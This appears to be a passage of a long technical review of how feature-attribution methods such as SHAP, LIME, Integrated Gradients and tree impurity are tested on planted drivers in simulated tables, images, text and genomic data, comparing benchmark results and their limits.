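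- Performance measures: the metrics, the cutoff k, the rule for ties, the rescaling and the number of replicates.

The protocol should also state how to handle replicates in which a model fails to fit. Leaving them out can favour a method that fails on the hardest data sets.

Ullmann and colleagues published their protocol before running the simulation, which compares ways of selecting inputs for regression models. The simulation uses ten predictors and ten noise variables, with distributions taken from a US health survey. In the protocol, they disclose that two of them invented one of the competing methods, and they arrange for a colleague who took no part in the planning to check the code.

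A protocol is weaker protection here than in medicine because researchers can run a simulation quickly and in private, unlike a clinical trial. Pawel and colleagues concede that a researcher can run a simulation until the results look right and register the plan afterwards. As additional safeguards, they suggest that the analyst work with shuffled method names until the analysis is final, or that one team generate the data and another analyse them. Researchers who change the plan after a pilot run can publish a dated new version that gives the reasons.

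### Confidence in a ranking

Some methods give a confidence level for the order of the inputs. Neuhof and Benjamini compare every pair of inputs with a paired t-test over the evaluation rows and correct the p-values for the number of tests. An input's best possible rank is one plus the number of inputs that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of inputs minus the number that score significantly lower. If one of ten inputs scores significantly higher than seven others and significantly lower than none, its rank is between 1 and 3.

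These intervals are meant to contain all the true ranks at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In simulations they contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. Coverage can fail when a few rows have extremely large scores.

Goldwasser and Hooker object that correcting for all pairs loses too much statistical power, since 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs. They instead test whether the input with the highest score really is the most important, given that it came first. If it passes, they test the second input against those ranked below it, and continue down the list until a test fails. Another version tests only whether the top k are the right set, in any order. Both versions assume that the scores are independent and roughly normal.

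In the invented example, suppose each of Model B's scores has a standard error of 0.01. X1 scores 0.30 and X2 scores 0.28, a difference with a p-value of 0.16, so their order remains uncertain. The lowest-scoring driver, X3, scores 0.26, and the highest-scoring irrelevant input, X4, scores 0.20. That difference has a p-value of about 0.00002, which confirms X1, X2 and X3 as the top three.

Goldwasser and Hooker also offer a procedure that keeps drawing samples for SHAP or LIME until a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data, has confirmed the top inputs. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would produce too many false confirmations, just as adding replicates until a method wins would.

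In these methods, an input's "true" rank is usually the rank it would get from unlimited evaluation rows or internal draws on one fitted model. If that model relies heavily on an irrelevant input, a large enough sample will confirm that input's high rank.

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals can also cover the uncertainty from training if each fitted model supplies one set of scores. They tried this with data on criminal defendants, training each model on a different sample of 3,000 people, and the ranks were still uncertain with ten models. In a test with planted drivers, each replicate could supply one set of scores, with the inputs matched by role. The intervals would then describe average ranks over new data sets.

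## Which methods have ranked planted drivers first, and where have they failed?

No attribution method has ranked the planted drivers first in every test. Most do well when each driver has its own effect and the model has enough rows to learn it. Failures are more informative than successes because a researcher can often trace them to one part of the test's design, such as drivers that act only in combination.

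### A few drivers among up to 2,048 inputs

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues tested about 20 ways of ranking inputs in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024). Every data set has 1,000 rows and a yes-or-no outcome. In four of the five designs, all inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they added irrelevant inputs step by step until the total reached 2,048. They measured capture with k equal to the number of drivers and with k at twice that number.

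The four designs build on each other:

- Ring has two drivers. The outcome is "yes" if the point with these two coordinates lies in a ring around the centre of a square.
- XOR, short for "exclusive or", also has two drivers. The outcome is "yes" if exactly one of them is above 0.5.
- Ring + XOR has four drivers, and the outcome is "yes" if either rule applies.
- Ring + XOR + sum adds two more drivers, which give a "yes" if their sum plus some noise is large enough.

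Each ring driver carries information about the outcome by itself. When one driver is 0.5, the outcome is "yes" for 46% of the other's possible values. That share is 71% at 0.8 and zero at 0 or 1, so a score that uses one input at a time can detect these differences.

An XOR driver, such as either of the two fair coins in the example from Ewald and colleagues, carries no information about the outcome by itself. The chance of a "yes" is 50% whatever value the driver takes, just as it would be for an irrelevant input. No formula that uses only the driver's column and the outcome can distinguish it from an irrelevant input, however many rows there are. This is true even of mutual information, which detects any kind of association between two variables.

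Decision trees have the same difficulty at their first split. Splitting the cases at 0.5 on one XOR driver leaves 50% "yes" in both groups, so the split gains nothing. A second split on the other driver would sort the cases perfectly, but the usual algorithm evaluates only one split at a time. It therefore picks an input that gives a small gain by chance, and with 2,000 irrelevant inputs, that input is rarely a driver.

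The table gives average capture in percent, with k equal to the number of drivers. Each average covers ten or eleven sizes, from the drivers alone up to 2,048 inputs. The last row gives the chance level averaged over the same sizes. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree models. The mRMR method favours inputs that are associated with the outcome and overlap little with those already chosen. LassoNet is a neural network that discards inputs during training.

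| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree impurity (random forest) | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| TreeSHAP (same forest) | 100 | 40 | 82 | 78 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11 | 82 | 75 |
| Mutual information | 93 | 18 | 40 | 41 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 30 | 57 | 34 | 54 |
| Guessing | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

Mutual information does no better than guessing on XOR, as expected. LassoNet averaged 82% on XOR, or 9/11. It found both drivers at all nine sizes up to 512 inputs, so it must have found neither at 1,024 or 2,048.

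When half the drivers were XOR drivers, mRMR still captured 82% of all drivers, which seems to contradict the account of XOR. The likely reason is that Passemiers and colleagues changed the rule slightly to keep "yes" and "no" equally common. In this design, a "yes" required the product of the two drivers' signed distances from 0.5 to exceed 0.034. The XOR rule therefore never gives a "yes" when one driver is close to 0.5, but gives one 43% of the time when that driver is 0 or 1. This means each XOR driver carries some information on its own, which makes the combined designs easier than they look.

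Integrated Gradients stands in for ten attribution methods that the researchers applied to the same kind of neural network. The ten methods' averages differ by less than five percentage points in every column, probably because the network itself was the problem. On the ring data, its predictions were close to chance with more than 32 inputs. Even after twelve hours of automated tuning per data set, the AUC with many inputs was only about 0.57 on the ring and XOR data. A network of this kind could also fit 1,000 random outcomes perfectly using 64 irrelevant inputs and no drivers, so it did not need the drivers to fit the training rows perfectly.

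An earlier version of the study, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), reached the same conclusion even though it penalised large network weights a thousand times more strongly. Small gaps in the table still mean little, because each result is an average across six overlapping training sets from the same 1,000 rows.

In the fifth design, seven inputs cause the outcome and 74 others are only correlated with it through indirect links. TreeSHAP placed an average of two of the seven causes among its top seven inputs, and most of the neural network methods placed one. The test counts only causes as drivers, but all of these methods work from associations in the data and do not measure causation.

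### Six models in 48 scenarios

XOR is an extreme case. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen covered a wider range of functions, with 50 replicates in each of 48 scenarios. They compared two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net, none of which they developed. They used linear, nonlinear, interaction and threshold versions of the outcome. In the threshold version, a driver has an effect only when its value is positive. Their larger set-up has 50 inputs: 15 drivers, five proxies and 30 irrelevant inputs.

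The table shows capture when LOCO ranks the inputs and k is the number of drivers.

| Model | Linear | Threshold | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| LightGBM | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| CatBoost | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Elastic net | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

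Random guessing would score about 0.35, because three in ten inputs are drivers in both set-ups, but in the scenarios where LOCO covered only 30 of the 50 inputs, half of those 30 are drivers.

The elastic net was the best model on the linear data but did no better than guessing on the interaction data, because it had not learned the interactions. Its avoidable prediction error there was 81% of the outcome's variance, and a model that always predicts the average would have 80%. No attribution method could have recovered the drivers from such a model.

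The other five models captured about four-fifths of the drivers on interactions, although some predicted better than others. The avoidable error was 22% and 27% of the variance for the two foundation models, and 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. A driver counts as captured if it scores higher than the irrelevant inputs, so a model can capture drivers even when its predictions are mediocre. Better predictions mattered more for the relative sizes of the scores, where the error was 0.03 for the foundation models and 0.04 to 0.06 for the boosted trees.

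Some scenarios were also harder than these averages suggest. With 1,000 rows, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9, capture on interactions averaged 0.75 for the boosted trees, 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. The foundation models' good overall averages therefore do not make them the safer choice when interacting drivers have close copies.

The foundation models had their largest advantage with marginal importance. In the nonlinear scenarios, they captured 94% and 91% of the inputs with positive marginal importance, against 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. Some of this lead may come from the boosted trees' tendency to overfit when they are given a single input but keep the settings tuned for all inputs. The foundation models were not tuned for each task, so reusing settings could not harm them in the same way. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that this may have affected both the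 marginal and the LOCO results, and their experiments do not show what separate tuning would have changed.

The SAGE results fit this explanation, because SAGE scores one fitted model without refitting it. On the nonlinear data, the foundation models captured 91% of the inputs with positive Shapley importance, and the boosted trees 90% to 91%. This evidence is only indirect, because SAGE was run only in the ten-input set-up, where the task is easier for every model. In that set-up, capture on interactions was between 0.89 and 0.96 for every model except the elastic net, which was again at chance.

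### Irrelevant inputs with many distinct values

All the inputs in these two studies are continuous. Tree impurity does much worse when some inputs are continuous and others have only a few categories, as in most medical data. Researchers have known about this bias since at least 2007, and Li and Melikechi (September 2026) proved where it comes from in simple cases.

The bias starts with the number of splits each input allows. A yes-or-no input allows one, an input with three categories allows three, and a continuous input with 200 different values allows 199. The algorithm tries them all and keeps the best, so an irrelevant continuous input has many more chances to look useful than an irrelevant yes-or-no input. Li and Melikechi prove that if no input is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split falls on a continuous input approaches 1 as the number of rows grows.

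Real drivers are affected too. Suppose the outcome is X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z is either −1 or 1, and all three parts have a variance of 1, so X and Z are equally important. The tree first splits on Z, which removes Z's share of the variance. Z is then constant within each group, so every later split has to use X. If the tree grows until it fits each training row exactly, these later splits account for the variance of both X and the noise. X therefore gets two-thirds of the total importance and Z gets one-third, however many rows there are.

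The proposed remedy, called jittering, adds a tiny random number to every categorical value. A value of 0 might become 0.00003, and 1 might become 0.99992. The categories remain distinct, but the tree can now split within a category, so it can fit as much noise with Z as with X. In the example, both scores approach one-half. Jittering spreads the noise evenly across the scores but does not remove it, so irrelevant inputs still receive some importance.

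Li and Melikechi tested their remedy on data with 200 rows, 25 continuous inputs and 25 yes-or-no inputs. Five inputs of each kind were drivers, and the noise had the same variance as the signal. In the correlated version, each yes-or-no input had a correlation of 0.71 with a continuous partner. The table gives the average AUC over 100 replicates. Conditional forests choose each split with a statistical test, and UFI corrects the impurity scores using rows that the tree did not train on.

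| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, jittered once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, jittered for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
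| XGBoost, jittered once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The ordinary random forest often ranked all 25 continuous inputs above all the yes-or-no inputs. Such a ranking cannot have an AUC above 0.75. At best, the five continuous drivers outscore all 40 irrelevant inputs, but the five yes-or-no drivers outscore only the 20 irrelevant inputs of their own kind, so 300 of the 400 pairs of a driver and an irrelevant input are in the correct order. The top ten inputs are all continuous, so they include at most five of the ten drivers.

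Jittering clearly helped random forests, but not XGBoost. The authors call its effect on XGBoost's rankings small because each jittered result is within one standard deviation of the original. But with 100 replicates, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.01, so the drop from 0.83 to 0.78 on the independent nonlinear data is probably real.

Jittering was more useful for XGBoost when the researchers chose which inputs to keep. They used a selection procedure, which Melikechi had helped develop, designed to keep the share of false discoveries below a chosen limit. That share tended to exceed the limit with ordinary XGBoost scores but mostly stayed below it with jittered scores. With ordinary random forest scores, the procedure selected all 25 continuous inputs and no others at almost every limit, so four-fifths of its selections were false.

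The same researchers designed the remedy and the test, and half the inputs in their data are the kind that the remedy helps. Still, the proof, the size of the improvement and the 100 replicates make the result for random forests convincing.

### Which inputs act together?

Scores for single inputs cannot show which drivers interact. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, propose a score for sets of inputs. It is how often the inputs occur together on decision paths throughout the forest, multiplied by how often they occur together on the paths followed by the case being explained, and rescaled for the size of the set. The score also records whether high or low values of each input matter.

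The planted data have 20 independent inputs and one or two interactions of two, three or four inputs each. An interaction is active, and adds 1 to the outcome, when all its inputs are below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that each interaction is active in about half the cases. Their metric is a form of full capture, the share of test cases in which every active interaction is among the ten highest-scored sets of inputs. They left out cases with no active interaction. The published shares imply about 100 simulated data sets per setting, with 100 test cases each.

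The table compares their score with TreeSHAP's interaction scores. Ranges cover four noise levels.

| Planted interactions | Authors' score, 1,000 rows | TreeSHAP, 1,000 rows | Authors' score, 10,000 rows | TreeSHAP, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two inputs | 100% | 0.1–0.8% | 100% | 0.1–0.5% |
| One of three inputs | 100% | 1–15% | 100% | 3–21% |
| One of four inputs | 99.9–100% | 0–0.02% | 100% | 0% |
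| Two of two inputs | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.04% | 99.9–100% | 0–0.01% |
| Two of three inputs | 39–91% | 0.03–0.3% | 99–99.8% | 0.1–1.3% |
| Two of four inputs | 7–26% | 0% | 59–79% | 0% |

At its best on a single pair, TreeSHAP found the pair about as often as random guessing would. With 20 inputs there are 1,350 possible sets of one to three inputs, so ten random guesses would include a given pair 0.7% of the time. The scoring was also more lenient for TreeSHAP, because it ignored whether the method had found the right direction of each effect.

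A calculation for the simplest case suggests that the two methods measured different things. Suppose a model has perfectly learned one interaction of two inputs. Its average prediction is 0.5, and it predicts 1 when both inputs are below the threshold of 0.71. Knowing only that one input is below the threshold raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.71, so each input has an effect of 0.207 by itself. The average and these two effects add up to 0.914, which leaves only 0.086 of the prediction of 1 for the interaction.

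When the interaction is inactive, its SHAP score is larger in magnitude, at −0.207 if one input is above the threshold and 0.5 if both are. The score measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, and this departure is smallest in the cases that Vuk and colleagues count as successes. For an interaction of four inputs, the score in an active case would be 0.0006, which random fluctuations in a forest's predictions can easily exceed.

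The comparison is therefore a fair reason for caution about using TreeSHAP to find threshold rules of this kind. It does not show that TreeSHAP miscalculates its scores, and the paper notes that the SHAP definition need not match the one it uses.

The test also favored their score, because the data follow the type of model for which they proved that their method works, with thresholds, independent inputs and interactions that share no inputs. They expect it to do worse when inputs are correlated. Even without correlation, it usually failed to find two four-input interactions in data with 1,000 rows. A tree has to split on all four inputs along one path before it can reveal such an interaction, and few training rows are left at that depth. At most noise levels in this setting, they got slightly better results by ignoring the individual case and counting paths over the whole forest.

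### Images, time series and small tables

Tests on images have been similarly disappointing. XAI-TRIS (Clark and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of XOR block images, in which no single block reveals the class. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge-detection filters.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (September 2026) used their model truth, the change in the model's output when part of the input changes, to test nine methods on three kinds of data. The methods included LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, though not every method suits every kind of data. The researchers conclude that current methods have significant limitations, but a low score does not mean the same thing in all three tests.

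The image test uses black silhouettes of artificial birds in 47 classes. The researchers trained the network partly on birds with missing parts, so incomplete birds fall within its training distribution.

Each time series records the distance from points along the bird's outline to a fixed centre, giving up to 1,251 values. Removing a wing changes the matching stretch of the series, but it can also change the length of the outline and shift all later values, so some of the measured effect may come from the shift rather than the wing. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for the images, but poor predictions don't make the answer key wrong, because the key is the model truth.

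The table test has only three inputs, and all of them are drivers. It cannot show whether a method separates drivers from irrelevant inputs, only whether it divides the credit correctly. The outcome is "yes" if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

where each input lies between 0 and 1. To measure an input's importance, the researchers lower it by 0.01 and record the change in the model's output. For such a small step, this is almost the same as the gradient, so the answer key favours gradient methods over those that compare the case with a distant baseline.

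The difference can reverse a ranking. When x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.2, the sum is 0.61, just enough for a "yes", and x₁ contributes 0.50 of it. But the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.95, so lowering x₁ slightly has less effect than lowering x₂ or x₃ by the same amount. If the network has learned the function well, the answer key ranks x₁ last. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which the researchers used, would rank it first. Each ranking is correct under its own definition of importance, so a poor result in this test is weak evidence against a method that uses a baseline.

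### A procedure built for ranking

Most attribution methods score all inputs, then sort them. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) proposes RAMPART, a procedure that focuses on the top-ranked inputs from the start. It repeatedly draws small random subsets of rows and inputs, fits a model to each, and averages every input's scores over the subsets that contain it. It then drops the lower-ranked half of the inputs and repeats the process on the rest, so most of its computing time goes to the inputs that are hardest to separate. RAMPART works with any existing importance score.

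In its developers' simulations, RAMPART ranked the top inputs more accurately than common importance scores did. Its developers also proved that it finds the correct order with high probability under certain conditions. It may do worse when drivers interact. If each subset contains a tenth of the inputs, two interacting drivers appear together in only about 1% of the subsets, and neither looks useful in the rest. RAMPART could then drop both in the first round. Larger subsets reduce this risk but need more computation.

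### What recurs and what does not

The most consistent finding is that attribution fails when the model has not learned the drivers. In the two clearest examples, the elastic net on interactions and the small neural networks on the ring data, changing the attribution method did not help. Interactions also lowered capture in every study that compared them with separate effects on otherwise similar data, at least for models that can learn both.

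New methods tend to perform best in their inventors' own tests. Jittering, RAMPART and the interaction score of Vuk and colleagues all did, and Katakam's gradient method mostly did. These results may still be right, but inventors naturally choose data with the problem their method solves. Passemiers and colleagues, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, compared methods developed by other people, and neither group found one that performed best on every task.

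Random forests' impurity scores were the best overall on the planted data of Passemiers and colleagues but the worst in most of the settings of Li and Melikechi. The studies' designs explain the difference. Impurity scores are biased towards inputs with many values. This bias cannot affect the ranking in the first study's main designs, where all inputs have the same continuous distribution, but it affects half the drivers in the second study. All effects in the second study are also additive, so a forest does not benefit from its ability to learn combinations of inputs.

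Neural networks have a similarly mixed record. The networks that failed in 2024 started from random weights and trained on 1,000 rows. The 2026 foundation models had already learned from many other tables, and they predicted better than boosted trees on all four kinds of function, even with 200 or 1,000 rows. But Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave them at most 50 inputs, while the older networks had to find two drivers among as many as 2,048, so the two studies do not show how much of the improvement would remain on such wide tables.

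## Do results on planted data carry over to real models and data?

Most planted tests have fewer and cleaner inputs than real data, and those inputs depend less on one another. A method that ranks first in a simulation may therefore not rank first on hospital records or photographs.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found such a change of rank. They tested how well an explanation can rebuild a model's predictions for new cases by adding up the effects it assigns to each input's value. If a temperature of 20 degrees adds 300 bicycle rentals and a weekday subtracts 50, the rebuilt prediction is the average plus 250. The score is R², which is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they do no better than the model's average prediction.

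Selbæk and Hammer compared explanations including SHAP and partial dependence, which sets an input to a given value in every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. They show that adding up these averages gives the best possible summary without interactions, provided the inputs are independent. In all five simulated designs with independent inputs, SHAP scored worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. But on 13 real data sets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and partial dependence 0.70, and SHAP scored better on 12 of them.

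Selbæk and Hammer attribute the reversal to dependence between inputs. When inputs are correlated, partial dependence evaluates the model on combinations that rarely occur, and the resulting curves can have the wrong height. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85, rescaling the curves raised R² from 0.54 to 0.81 for a neural network, but it made almost no difference when the inputs were independent. This is good evidence that dependence between inputs makes partial dependence less accurate. However, the real data sets differ from the simulated ones in other ways, so input dependence may not explain the whole reversal.

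### What failure on an easy task shows

The usual reply to the objection is that planted tasks are easy, so a method that fails them is also likely to fail harder ones. Yang and Kim (2019) make this argument in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, but concede that passing guarantees nothing about performance on real images.

Failure on planted data is stronger evidence than success, but only about real tasks that share the difficulty. Mutual information cannot find XOR drivers, which is a reason not to use it where inputs may act only in combination. That failure is little evidence about how it performs on data in which each driver has its own effect. A planted task can also be harder than a real one in some respect. Lee and colleagues built their networks by hand to get a controlled environment, not to copy real conditions, and these networks seem to exaggerate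 one weakness of Integrated Gradients.

Passing an easy test rules out some mistakes. While developing their software, Selbæk and Hammer found that a popular LIME program stores two copies of its coefficients, one with the signs flipped. Reading the wrong copy reversed every explanation. They now check for this by running LIME on a model whose prediction is known to rise with one input.

### Planting a signal in real photographs and text

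Some tests plant a known signal in real photographs or text, which keeps much of the complexity of real data. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Using the same 100,000 images, they trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They didn't know exactly how much a dog should matter to either network, but it should matter more to the object network. Removing the objects confirmed this, since the object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly.

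Yang and Kim then used three measures:

- how much more attribution the object received in the object network than in the scene network
- how often the scene network's attribution for the object was lower than for the scenery it covered
- how often attribution stayed about the same after they added a dog-like pattern that barely changed the network's output

Plain gradients did well on the last two measures but poorly on the first. Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, did well on all three. Most of the other methods gave the meaningless dog pattern much more attribution in over 80% of images.

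In another experiment, Yang and Kim put dogs in only some kinds of scene. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network could still recognise those scenes from the scenery alone. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so the network evidently used them, although nothing in the design forced it to.

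In Zhou and colleagues' design, a network has to use the planted feature to predict the labels accurately. They take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a label by coin toss, so nothing in the original picture predicts the label. They then alter the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50% and about a 0.3% chance of reaching at least 60% on 200 test images, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

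More generally, if each of two labels is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r. If a network reliably exceeds that limit, it must be using the alteration. The network may also recognise the negative class by the missing watermark, so the place where a watermark could appear counts as relevant in every image.

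Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost all the attribution in these networks should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so evenly spread attribution would have scored 40%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP's result is about 0.48. No method was reliable for the less visible alterations, which people most need help finding.

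The text version used beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have been using the articles. Its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review, should therefore have been concentrated on the articles. But articles received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

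Attention's results varied so much when the model was retrained that a single run could have made the method look either excellent or useless. In a version where only the articles (words such as "the") in one half of each review indicated the label, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs in one data set, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

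Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before any real analysis. The developer trains a network that must use a known signal, then checks whether the planned attribution method finds it.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers have since planted other signals. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors, trigger patterns that a network learns to respond to from tampered training images, and treats the trigger as the known answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* includes brain scans with artificial lesions, whose irregular shapes and varied surroundings are closer to a medical task than blocks on a noisy background. For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses Integrated Gradients, LIME and a new attention-based method to detect words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts.

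*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* handles the background problem differently from Zhou and colleagues. Its training and test images have different backgrounds, so memorising the training backgrounds would not help a network on the test images. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an accurate network uses the planted shape, although this does not prove it.

A heat map can also miss a planted signal because the signal is absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. The researchers traced these errors to the square by finding the training images that had most influenced the predictions, which were sheep with red squares.

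### Adding and removing words

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested whether attribution can find what changed inside a language model after a small edit to a sentence. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity at one layer of a model as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. Xie and Al-Moubayed used 32,768 features for GPT-2 Small. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score the features.

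They then made 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. The edit either removed the only emotional word from a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. Features counted as relevant if their activity changed between the two sentences, and the test was whether SHAP scored them above randomly chosen others.

| | Word removed | Word inserted |
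|---|---|---|
| SHAP's AUC | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| Language model reacted in the expected direction | 77% | 70% |

SHAP did little better than guessing on removed words, although removing them usually changed the language model's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured this change by how much higher the model scored "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. They suggest that removing a word changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found that attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

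However, the edits also differ in position. The inserted clause always comes at the end of the sentence, where Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features, while a removed word can be anywhere. This may explain some of the gap between 0.520 and 0.792. The answer key is also less certain than a planted driver, because an added clause can change features unrelated to sentiment.

The study also compared how SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method ranked features for a small neural classifier, and found correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between the rankings. Xie and Al-Moubayed then boosted the features one at a time and measured the effect on the language model. The size of the scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of the effects, and the sign of a score did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

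Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. However, the scores explain the classifier, while the boosting test measures the language model's own output, so a score could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail the test. The results also come from one layer of one small model on one task.

### Causal variants in real human genomes

In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) used planted data to decide how far to trust a real analysis. Their network predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants, but they had data from only 217 people.

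The planted test used simulated people assembled from a panel of real human genomes. This preserved linkage, the correlation between variants that people tend to inherit together. Of the 1,654 variants, 30 caused the simulated disease, so guessing would give an average precision of about 0.018. In the main version, variants interacted in pairs and their effects were not proportional to the number of copies. In a control version, all effects simply added up.

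The table gives average precision on the planted data, except in the last column, which gives results from a deletion test on real patients. The test resets the highest-scored variants one by one and measures the area under the prediction curve. A lower area is better.

| Method | 200 people | 500 people | 2,000 people | 2,000 people, additive effects | Real patients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
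| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, valid values only | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline near the data | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cohort paths | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Niwarthana and colleagues' own method, cohort paths, works like Integrated Gradients but replaces the straight line with a route through the genotypes of other people in the data.

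With 200 people, the methods scored 6 to 11 times the chance level, but a doctor could not rely on any single variant they picked. For example, the average precision would be 0.19 if 19% of the variants were causal at every point down the list until all 30 causal variants had appeared. The top 100 would then contain 19 causal variants, compared with about 2 from guessing, and the other 81 would not be causal. A laboratory that can test 100 variants would still find this list very useful.

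A very different list, with causal variants in all of the top five places and the other 25 causal ones scattered at random, would also have an average precision of about 0.19. But an analyst with real data would have no way of knowing where the reliable part of that list ended.

Linkage explains part of the low precision, because no method can separate a causal variant from a near-copy. When Niwarthana and colleagues also gave credit for variants whose squared correlation with a causal one was above 0.8, the best result with 200 people rose from 0.19 to 0.31, which still left most of the shortfall unexplained.

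The researchers decided in advance not to use the real rankings to identify causal variants if recovery was poor with 200 people. It was poor, so they call those rankings weak evidence about individual variants. Recovery is probably somewhat worse on the real data than in the simulation, since only about 150 of the 217 people were in the training set.

The deletion test on real patients ranks the six methods in the same order as the main planted test, apart from a tie at the top. The additive version of the planted test could not have predicted this order, because all six methods scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on it. There was some reason to expect the main version to match better, because a network that allowed non-additive effects had predicted better on real patients than one that did not (an AUC of 0.732 against 0.681). Still, this is one data set, and the researchers' own method is at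 the top.

### Deletion tests and known answers

On planted data, researchers can check whether a deletion test reaches the same verdict as the known answer.

Baer and colleagues ran this test on their time series with hidden patterns. For each series, they replaced the highest-scored moments first, then started again with the lowest-scored ones, and compared how much confidence the model lost each time. With a good attribution, the first loss should be larger. In six of the eight data sets, attributions scored better on this test for the class with the shorter or weaker pattern, whereas they usually scored better for the other class when checked against the known answer.

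Feature occlusion, for example, scores each part of a series by hiding it and measuring the change in the prediction. For one of the networks, its chance-corrected average precision on sine waves was 0.68 for strong waves and 0.31 for weak ones. When the researchers replaced time points with zeros, the deletion scores were 0.23 for strong waves and 0.56 for weak ones. Across individual series of the same class and data set, the average correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

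Both kinds of evaluation gave fairly low scores on level shifts, where the series jumps to a higher value for a while, and the scores differed little between the classes. Baer and colleagues think the attribution methods marked mainly the edges of the shift. That would lower both scores, because the answer key counts the whole shift as relevant, and deleting a few moments near the edges leaves most of the shift in place.

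Redundancy can make a deletion test misleading even when the attribution is perfect. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model predicts "yes" if either of two inputs is active. If both are active, deleting one changes nothing, so the test scores that input as useless. Unfamiliar inputs also make the test misleading, as they did in the hand-built colour network.

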